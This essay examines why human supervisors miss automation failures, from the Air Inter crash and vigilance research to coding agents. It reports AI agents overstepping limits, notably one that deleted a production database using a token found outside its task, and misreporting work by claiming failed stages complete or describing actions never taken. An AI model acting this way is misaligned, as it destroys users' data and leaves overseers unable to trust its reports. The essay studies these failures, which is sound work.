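On the night of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that the pilots could set the autopilot's descent as a slope in degrees, in flight path angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode. They used the same knob to set either target and pushed it to switch modes. The same window displayed a downward slope of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

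Investigators concluded from the cockpit voice recording that the crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, which would be a little under 900 feet per minute at a typical approach speed of 150 knots. With the autopilot engaged, the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, and the crew did not correct it. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it. Some 15 seconds later, an automatic voice called out 200 feet above the ground, and the aircraft crashed almost immediately.

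The investigators could establish the descent rate, but they had to infer the mode error from the match between the two numbers. They thought it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood which mode was active, failed to change it properly or set the wrong value. They called it very improbable, but did not rule out, that the control unit had malfunctioned because of a faulty button or a corrupted value.

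If the probable explanation is right, the autopilot followed its instructions exactly. The active mode was displayed beside the number and on the main flight instruments, but the two pilots were focused on lining up with the runway and had skipped several required spoken checks. The mode error was one of several causes. The pilots had never flown together, and the investigators described a serious lack of communication between them. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not require and which had produced many false alarms in trials in the 1970s.

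The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, according to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). Seven weeks earlier, another A320 he was flying had unexpectedly begun descending at 5,000 feet per minute, and he had overridden the autopilot and levelled off. The airline and the manufacturer suggested wind shear or his use of the airbrakes as the cause, but never established it. He had therefore recently noticed and corrected a steeper descent than the one at Strasbourg, which surprised him too close to the ground to recover.

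The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* records that the commission also thought the design of the controls could have contributed. After the accident, Airbus changed the display to show all four digits of the vertical speed, so "-33" became "-3300".

### Searching for disagreements in advance

Engineers can look for some of these traps before anyone uses the machine. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) describes a method for doing this. The analyst models the machine as a set of states, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another, and models the user's beliefs about the machine in the same way. A program runs both models on the same events and searches for points where they differ on something the user needs to know. It also searches for moments when the machine can do something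 the user's model omits, or cannot do something the user expects. The user's model can be much simpler than the machine, provided it never merges two states that require different actions.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied a similar idea to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002). In a simulator study, a crew had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode. The captain then adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of that mode and cancelled the instruction to level off, so the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. Rushby wrote down the autopilot's modes and a simple version of what a pilot would believe about them. A model checker, a program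 that explores every state a system can reach, then found the same kind of sequence automatically.

An invented example shows how the search works. A coding agent can be connected to a test database or to the production database that customers use, and the supervisor switches between them with a command. If the connection drops, the agent reconnects to production, its saved default, without displaying a message. The supervisor doesn't know the agent does this, so a reconnection doesn't change their belief about which database is connected. The table shows the real state followed by the believed state after each event.

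| Real state / believed state | Supervisor selects test | Supervisor selects production | Agent reconnects |
|---|---|---|---|
| test / test | test / test | production / production | **production / test** |
| production / production | test / test | production / production | production / production |
| production / test | test / test | production / production | production / test |

Starting from test / test, the program follows every event from every pair it reaches until it finds no new pairs. It reaches three of the four possible pairs, including one in which the agent is in production while the supervisor believes it is in test. A single reconnection is enough to cause this mismatch. If the supervisor then tells the agent to delete all the customer records and load sample data, which would be sensible for a test database, the supervisor has made a mode error, and the agent will correctly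 carry out the instruction on the production database.

If the agent reconnects to whichever database it was using before, this disagreement cannot occur, and neither can the one that arises if the agent always reconnects to test. Running the search again with that second repair shows that a supervisor working in production can end up in test without knowing it. They may then announce that a fix is live when no customer has received it. That is much less harmful than deleting the records, but the program cannot compare their harm, so someone has to judge which disagreements matter.

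The method's weak point is its description of the user, which an analyst has to assemble from manuals, training or interviews. Real supervisors differ from one another and forget things. A clean result shows only that a supervisor could keep track of the machine if they held the assumed beliefs and noticed every displayed change. Like formal verification, the method suits the parts of an agent that have a manageable number of states, such as its permissions, its credentials and the environment it is connected to.

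### The PocketOS deletion

Those parts failed together at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to run their businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident two days later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

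The agent needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, and within nine seconds Railway's system had deleted the volume holding the production data, without requiring confirmation. The backups stored with it were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

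When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane calls this a confession. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards, on request, is weak evidence of what led to the action, although this one fits the command the agent sent.

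Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered the database with all of PocketOS's data. It had off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, when he believed three months of data might be lost for good.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but admitted that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Either way, Crane was mistaken about how much authority he had left available to the agent.

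Abdelwahab also said that someone who deleted a volume from Railway's web dashboard could undo it within 48 hours, while the same request through the programming interface took effect immediately. A person who had learned from the dashboard that deletions were reversible would have been wrong about the programming interface, which the agent used. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there as well.

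None of this required a component to malfunction. The token was valid, and Railway's system treated the command as it would one from any other program. The only barrier that might have stopped the agent was the rule in its instructions, and a language model can fail to follow an instruction. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) compares, for 30 public incidents with coding agents, the limit each user had stated with the one the code enforced. Most of the users were experienced developers with access to logs and often to the source code, but they still had trouble telling an enforced rule from an instruction the model was supposed to follow. Thirty cases cannot show how common the problem is.

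### What users of coding agents report

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 code repositories for episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. An episode could have more than one label.

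| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 3% |

Faulty code accounted for a fairly small share of developers' objections. Much more often, the agent broke a rule they had stated or interpreted a request in a reasonable way that they had not intended. In one case, it took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. Tang and colleagues traced 44% of the misreadings to a gap in the developer's instruction. Agents also exceeded their authority by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. The table probably understates the share of faulty code, though, since developers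 often fix small errors themselves without writing a complaint.

About 90% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. However, the severity labels behind these figures were the least accurate in the study, matching the human experts' verdict in 64 cases out of 100. More important, the method could find only failures that a developer had noticed and complained about during the session.

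The same restriction weakens another of the study's results. Among the 9% of episodes with a visible resolution, developers had to push back in 91%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3%. If an agent corrected its own mistake before the developer objected, the study would seldom have counted the case as an episode.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than obedience to constraints or honest reporting, because working code is easier to measure. Constraints were broken in 49% of episodes in command-line sessions, compared with 32% in code editors. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks on the command line, and when agents there caused damage, it more often reached beyond the code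 to the wider project or outside systems.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) starts from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, from which it extracts 6,623 reported failures and sorts them into 23 types. It excludes cases in which the agent was not capable of the task and covers those in which the agent handled the work in a way its user did not expect. The most common failure was running on without making progress (15%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13%), departing from the expected course of work (12%) and reporting actions the agent never took (10%). One user complained of approving a plan and then finding that the agent "quietly does something else".

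The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five types. Users expected the types they considered more serious to be less noticeable (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated both bypassing a security control and taking a drastic step without asking as serious and hard to notice. If their expectations are accurate, an average detection rate is too optimistic, because supervisors mostly catch the less serious failures.

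The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and they rated scenarios rather than failures in progress. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had not. Rare failures could therefore seem more serious and harder to notice because few raters had experienced them. Some participants may also have experienced these failures without ever finding out.

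The Reddit percentages reflect what annoys people enough to write about it, and they are a poor measure of how common each failure is. The Reddit ranking had practically no correlation with the share of participants who said they had experienced each type. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure unaided, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, but it was among the failures that participants recognised most often once they saw a description.

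Benchmarks can detect failures that users miss, because they check the work independently. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents that had to keep extending their own code over many stages. Failing agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and seldom ran out of time. Many reported success. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its stages and reported 26% of those failures as complete without naming any shortcoming. Grok 4.7 failed 86% and reported 82% of those failures in the same way. A supervisor who read only the final reports would have been misled on about 11% of all stages with Opus 5.5 and about 71% with Grok 4.7.

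In many failed sessions, the agent had already seen evidence of the defect. While converting a program from Python 2 to a current version, Claude Fable 5.1 ran a type checker that flagged 11 methods, and it judged them acceptable. A supervisor who saw only the summary would not have known that the checker had flagged anything. Supervisors could not have identified failures from session length either, since passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

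### What counts as an automation failure

People disagree about whether all these cases are failures of automation. Woods and Sarter reported that after such an accident, designers often say the system "performed as designed" and blame the crew. Critics of automation blame the machine. Woods and Sarter thought both sides were wrong to treat people and technology as separate parts, one of which must have broken, and described the accidents as breakdowns in coordination. Flight International reports that the court in the Air Inter case acquitted Bernard Ziegler, who had been Airbus's chief engineer, of charges relating to the aircraft's design.

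The definition of automation failure also affects experiments. To study how people cope with such failures, researchers have to make the automation fail, and the simplest way is to switch it off or make it give a wrong answer. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that a definition limited to such malfunctions is too narrow, and they describe three aviation events that do not fit it. Someone who copes well when an autopilot disconnects with a loud warning may still be unable to cope when it is working normally in the wrong mode. Skraaning and Jamieson also reject definitions that include any trouble involving a machine, since a theory that covers everything predicts very little. They propose a taxonomy that includes failures of the automation and other difficulties that it causes for people.

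The article drew fifteen commentaries. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface tells the crew, both when the automation has broken down and when it is working as designed. This fits Air Inter well, where displaying two extra zeros was a plausible remedy, but it fits PocketOS less well. A clearer screen might have led Crane to choose a different token, but nobody was looking at a screen when the agent used the one Crane chose.

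Cooke's commentary, *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures in a system of many people and many machines, which would include Railway's designers and Air Inter's decision about warning equipment. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points out that the concept of automation failure becomes harder to apply as the system's boundaries expand, and argues for keeping several definitions. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a complementary classification based on whether people act from practised skill, rules or deeper knowledge.

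Chiou's pluralism seems most sensible, because the right definition depends on its use. An engineer looking for a faulty button needs the narrow one, while an organisation estimating how often its agents will fall short of what it needs should use a broader one. In the data from Tang and colleagues, faulty code and malformed commands together account for at most 21% of the episodes in which developers objected, so an organisation that counted only those as failures would miss about four-fifths of the episodes.

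With language-model agents, even the narrow definition is hard to apply, because the supervisor's request is often the only specification of the job. Most people would call it a malfunction when an agent ignores a clear instruction, but they might call it a misunderstanding when the agent fills a gap in a vague one. The people who labelled the sessions for Tang and colleagues often disagreed about cases between these two. Two human experts working independently gave the same cause for only 65 out of 100 episodes.

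## Why people watching a reliable agent miss its failures

The Air Inter cockpit displayed the active descent mode in two places, and both pilots overlooked it. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s why people miss things they could easily have seen, and their experiments distinguish four effects. First, people detect less the longer they keep watch (the vigilance decrement). Second, people busy with other work check a steadily performing machine too little (automation complacency). Third, people miss rare things more often than common ones, even in the first few minutes of a watch. Fourth, people follow a machine's wrong advice, or take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well, despite having better evidence within reach (automation bias).

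In real work the four causes usually occur together, and it is seldom clear which of them led someone to miss a failure. Experiments can separate them because they depend on different factors: how long the person has been watching, what else they have to do, how often failures occur and what information the machine displays.

### Time on watch

In the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that signalled German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

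Mackworth had people watch a blank clock face for two hours. Its single pointer moved one small step a second, but about 12 times in each half-hour it moved a double step, which the watcher had to report. Roughly one step in 150 was therefore a signal. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Interrupting the watch with a telephone call or a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing, reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since Mackworth.

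With other tasks, later researchers found that the fall is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. But Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory saw no fall in detections in a 1963 study. In the same decade, Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed many signals throughout. Jerison, by contrast, gave people three displays to watch and found that performance declined from the first signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the effect of complexity "perplexing". Work by Fisk and Schneider offers one clue. They trained people over several hundred trials until they could do a detection task almost without effort. Performance on that task stayed steady, while performance on tasks that still needed deliberate attention declined.

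The vigilance decrement is therefore mainly a problem for someone who must watch continuously for something brief, such as the person behind the wheel of a self-driving test car. A developer who returns after an hour to read a finished code change has not been watching continuously, so the decrement does not explain why they miss a fault in the first minute of reading.

### Sensitivity and criterion

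A falling detection rate has at least two possible causes. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these causes by counting both misses and false alarms. For a supervisor, a hit is objecting to a real failure, a miss is letting one through, and a false alarm is objecting to a correct action.

Signal detection theory assumes that each action seems more or less suspicious to the supervisor. Failures seem more suspicious than correct actions on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the supervisor objects. A stricter criterion reduces both hits and false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity reduces hits without reducing false alarms.

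Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should place the criterion at

*d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′*

standard deviations above the average correct action, where *p* is the share of cases that are failures. The rarer the failures, the higher the criterion. The table shows what happens to an illustrative ideal observer with a d′ of 2, who never tires and always looks.

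| Share of cases that are failures | Failures caught | Correct actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

When 1% of cases are failures, the criterion is 3.3 standard deviations above the average correct action, while the average failure is only 2 above it. The observer lets an average failure through because an action that looks that suspicious is still more likely to be correct. In 1,000 cases, this observer misses 9 of the 10 failures and raises about one false alarm per 2,000 cases. The criterion that was best when 50% of cases were failures would catch 8 of the 10 but raise 157 false alarms.

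This result depends heavily on the assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If missing a failure is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at a 1% failure rate is the same as it was at 50%, and the observer should again catch 84% of failures. A supervisor guarding a production database ought to be closer to that case. But people who adjust their criterion to the frequency of failures may not also adjust it to the stakes.

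*The vigilance decrement* traces a dispute, running since 1963, over whether people miss more signals as a watch goes on because they become less sensitive to them or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that the criterion consistently becomes stricter during a watch and that a loss of sensitivity is fairly unusual. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in modern vigilance tasks raise hardly any false alarms. False alarms then have no room to fall, so a stricter criterion reduces only the hits, and the usual formulas count this as lost sensitivity. They added non-targets that closely resembled the targets, which produced more false alarms. When they compared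 targets with these lookalikes only, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained.

Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the literature. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal and found both lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, as well as a third cause, lapses, in which the person fails to respond at all. Other researchers applied this method to a large existing data set and found evidence of lapses where earlier analyses had found a loss of sensitivity.

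The stricter criterion has held up best in this dispute. Craig offered one explanation for it, which links time on watch to the table above. He proposed that people start a session expecting more signals than they will get, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. His analysis of 30 published studies supported the idea. If he is right, part of the decline in reports that looks like fatigue comes from people learning that failures are rare.

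### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used simulated airport baggage screening to test whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants decided whether each image of a bag contained a target object. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Untrained people in such experiments can miss more than 40% of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

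Reading medical images is closer to code review than watching Mackworth's clock is. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments vanish, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A finished code change also stays available for as long as the reviewer wants to look at it. People miss rare targets even when the display doesn't vanish, partly because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

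One notable study only partly replicated the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Participants had seen the targets but had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "absent" and could not stop in time. Wolfe's group then offered the same option in a harder baggage task, and many of the misses remained. The habit of pressing "absent" therefore explains some of the effect in easy, fast searches and much less of it in difficult ones. Both explanations may apply to approval prompts, which people often answer by pressing the same key.

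Expertise does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers looking for hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure comes from undercover tests in which investigators tried to get items past the screeners, so it reflects concealment as well as rarity. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) treat the effect as a shift in criterion and note that targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

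A good coding agent puts its supervisor in the same position. Bainbridge's argument implied that supervisors become less likely to notice failures as failures become rarer, and in the illustrative table this happens even to an ideal observer. When an agent improves from 1 failure in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the share of failures the observer catches falls from 10% to 0.7%, so the observer contributes almost nothing.

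### Busy people and steady machines

Experiments on complacency test whether people stop checking a machine that seems to be doing its job. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the person was supposed to catch.

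The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed. This group included people whose routine was constantly poor, so the steadiness of its performance mattered as much as the quality. Changes in performance seem to have kept the other participants checking.

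In a second experiment, people who had nothing to do except monitor the systems detected the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This limits the finding to people with other work competing for their attention, whereas Mackworth's observers did badly even with a single task. Most supervisors of coding agents do have other work, since being able to do something else is a large part of the appeal of using an agent.

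Parasuraman and colleagues put "complacency" in quotation marks, and the word remains contentious because it suggests that the person is at fault. Missing a failure shows only that the person was not looking at the right moment. Someone who divides their attention sensibly among several tasks will also miss some failures, and critics argue that checking a dependable machine infrequently can be rational.

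The mechanism is also uncertain. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* studied 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA as they supervised automation of varying reliability. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was, although it did affect how engaged people were with the task. This counts against the natural guess that a reliable machine lets the mind wander, but 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The result does fit the single-task finding, in which reliability also made no difference.

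### Following the machine's advice

In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students did a simulated flight task with instruments that were always right. Some also had a computer that monitored the same instruments and recommended actions. It was usually right, and the students knew it could be wrong. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students with only the instruments. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

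Missing an event because the machine gave no alert is an error of omission, and acting on its wrong advice is an error of commission. Omission errors look much like complacency, and in many real cases nobody could tell the two apart. Commission errors differ because the person has looked at the recommendation and given it more weight than better evidence.

The same result appears among medical experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

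Automation bias does not seem to require competing tasks, as complacency does. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found the bias in people doing a single task, mainly when they were making a diagnosis and the aid's answer was hard to verify. Code review fits this description fairly well. The reviewer can quickly see that the tests pass and read the agent's confident summary, but reading a few hundred lines of code takes longer.

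### Approving by habit

An agent that asks permission for every command gives its supervisor a long series of small decisions, nearly all of which have the same right answer. Anthropic tested how well people make these decisions in an experiment it published in August 2026, when it made its automated check the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded the tester's answer but never ran the command.

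Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the tester approved. Testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. Neither stopped the other 110, about a tenth. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

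The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, in which the habit of approving grows stronger as harmless prompts pile up. But fatigue may not explain the whole fall. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, the late figure would include more careless testers as well as more tired ones. Five in six testers also approved the command even near the start, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the misses. Many testers may have brought the habit from their normal work.

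Most of the testers probably didn't read the prompt. If they rejected harmless commands at the 3% rate at which users reject permission requests in ordinary use, their hit rate of 13.6% would mean a d′ of about 0.8, which is very low for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. People who had read the prompts and merely given the agent the benefit of the doubt should have had a much higher d′. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of people, but it suggests lapses more than a strict criterion.

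The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. That probably made them less careful than a developer with a live database, though knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, and "clearly dangerous" commands planted by a tester may be easier for an automated check to catch than the ones that agents produce by mistake. These limitations could easily change the size of the gap, but they seem unlikely to make 13.6% reassuring.

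The 97% approval rate in ordinary use is weaker evidence, since most requests deserve approval. Users' settings are stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. These users have openly decided how much the prompts are worth to them. Users who leave the prompts on but approve without reading are no better protected, and they are interrupted more often.

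### Checking without finding

People can also miss failures while making an effort to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a requirement but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

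In one task, the agent wrote code to total a club member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). They usually did not suspect that they had missed anything, and they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%). Time spent was a much better sign than confidence of whether they had caught the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

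In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the compulsory tests. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants examined a risk that the task raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. Five participants had this evidence but did not see what it meant. One participant described the more common way of missing the defect: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

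That is a fairly pure case of automation bias, with the test result serving as the automated advice. Asking the agent to check its own code makes the problem worse, because the misunderstanding that produced the defect will often survive the check. In the study, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

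A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If this result holds up, a single success is enough to restore a supervisor's trust, and a reliable agent succeeds almost all the time.

This result may not hold up. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all the silent defects, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one (40% compared with 39%). The counts also don't quite add up. Forty per cent of the 35 later defects is 14, but the two groups account for only 13. If the missing one belonged to the second group, its score would be 2 out of 11, and the simplest test of the difference would no longer reach statistical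 significance.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had actually performed. In the second half they resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they understood their findings better. Some also realised that the tasks contained traps. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

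Because of that awareness, the figures may overstate how well real supervisors do. A third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third a visible one, so failures were far more common than they would be with an agent reliable enough to use. The rarity experiments suggest that people would do worse when only one change in a hundred is faulty. On the other hand, professionals working on their own product have more reason to spend the extra five minutes, and several participants said they had checked less because the tasks felt unimportant.

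### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour. The job of the single operator behind the wheel was to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

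The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept changing the classification. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

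Even then the car did not brake, because Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay during which the software checked the hazard or the operator could act. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When the delay ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from Herzberg. It sounded an alert and began to slow down. In signal detection terms, Uber had given the machine a strict criterion and was relying on the operator to catch what it missed. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other.

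The operator had been out for about 45 minutes, and the car had been driving itself for the last 19. She had repeatedly looked down towards her phone during the trip, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about a second before it. She touched the steering wheel just before the impact and braked after it. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

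All the conditions from the laboratory were present. The operator had been on watch for more than half an hour, emergencies were rare, the car had been driving steadily, and she had given herself a second task. Experiments cannot establish how much each condition contributed that night. A television programme is also a much stronger distraction than anything Mackworth's observers had, and describing the crash as a vigilance decrement would be too generous to her. The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because of her phone.

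The board also listed among the contributing causes Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. Uber prohibited operators from using phones, and cameras in the cars could have shown whether they obeyed, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people. Uber then removed the second, so one person had to watch the road and handle the system's messages, and nobody else in the car could notice if that person stopped watching. The board also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing, and cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as another factor.

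The legal system divided the responsibility differently. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

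## How often a supervisor should check

The Tempe operator had been looking at a phone, so few people would argue that she checked the road often enough. Most missed failures are harder to judge. If a machine fails once a year and every look at it takes time from other work, a sensible person will look rarely, and will probably be busy with something else when it fails. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A missed failure is not enough to show that someone was complacent. A researcher would have to work out how often that person should have looked, then show that they looked less often. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

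### The dispute over complacency

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that the concept of complacency replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour into measurable parts. If the only evidence that a pilot was complacent is that he missed a failure, complacency cannot explain why he missed it. They also argued that no observation could refute such an explanation, and that people apply it to situations far outside its original scope. They wanted researchers to study what people do and rely less on guesses about their state of mind.

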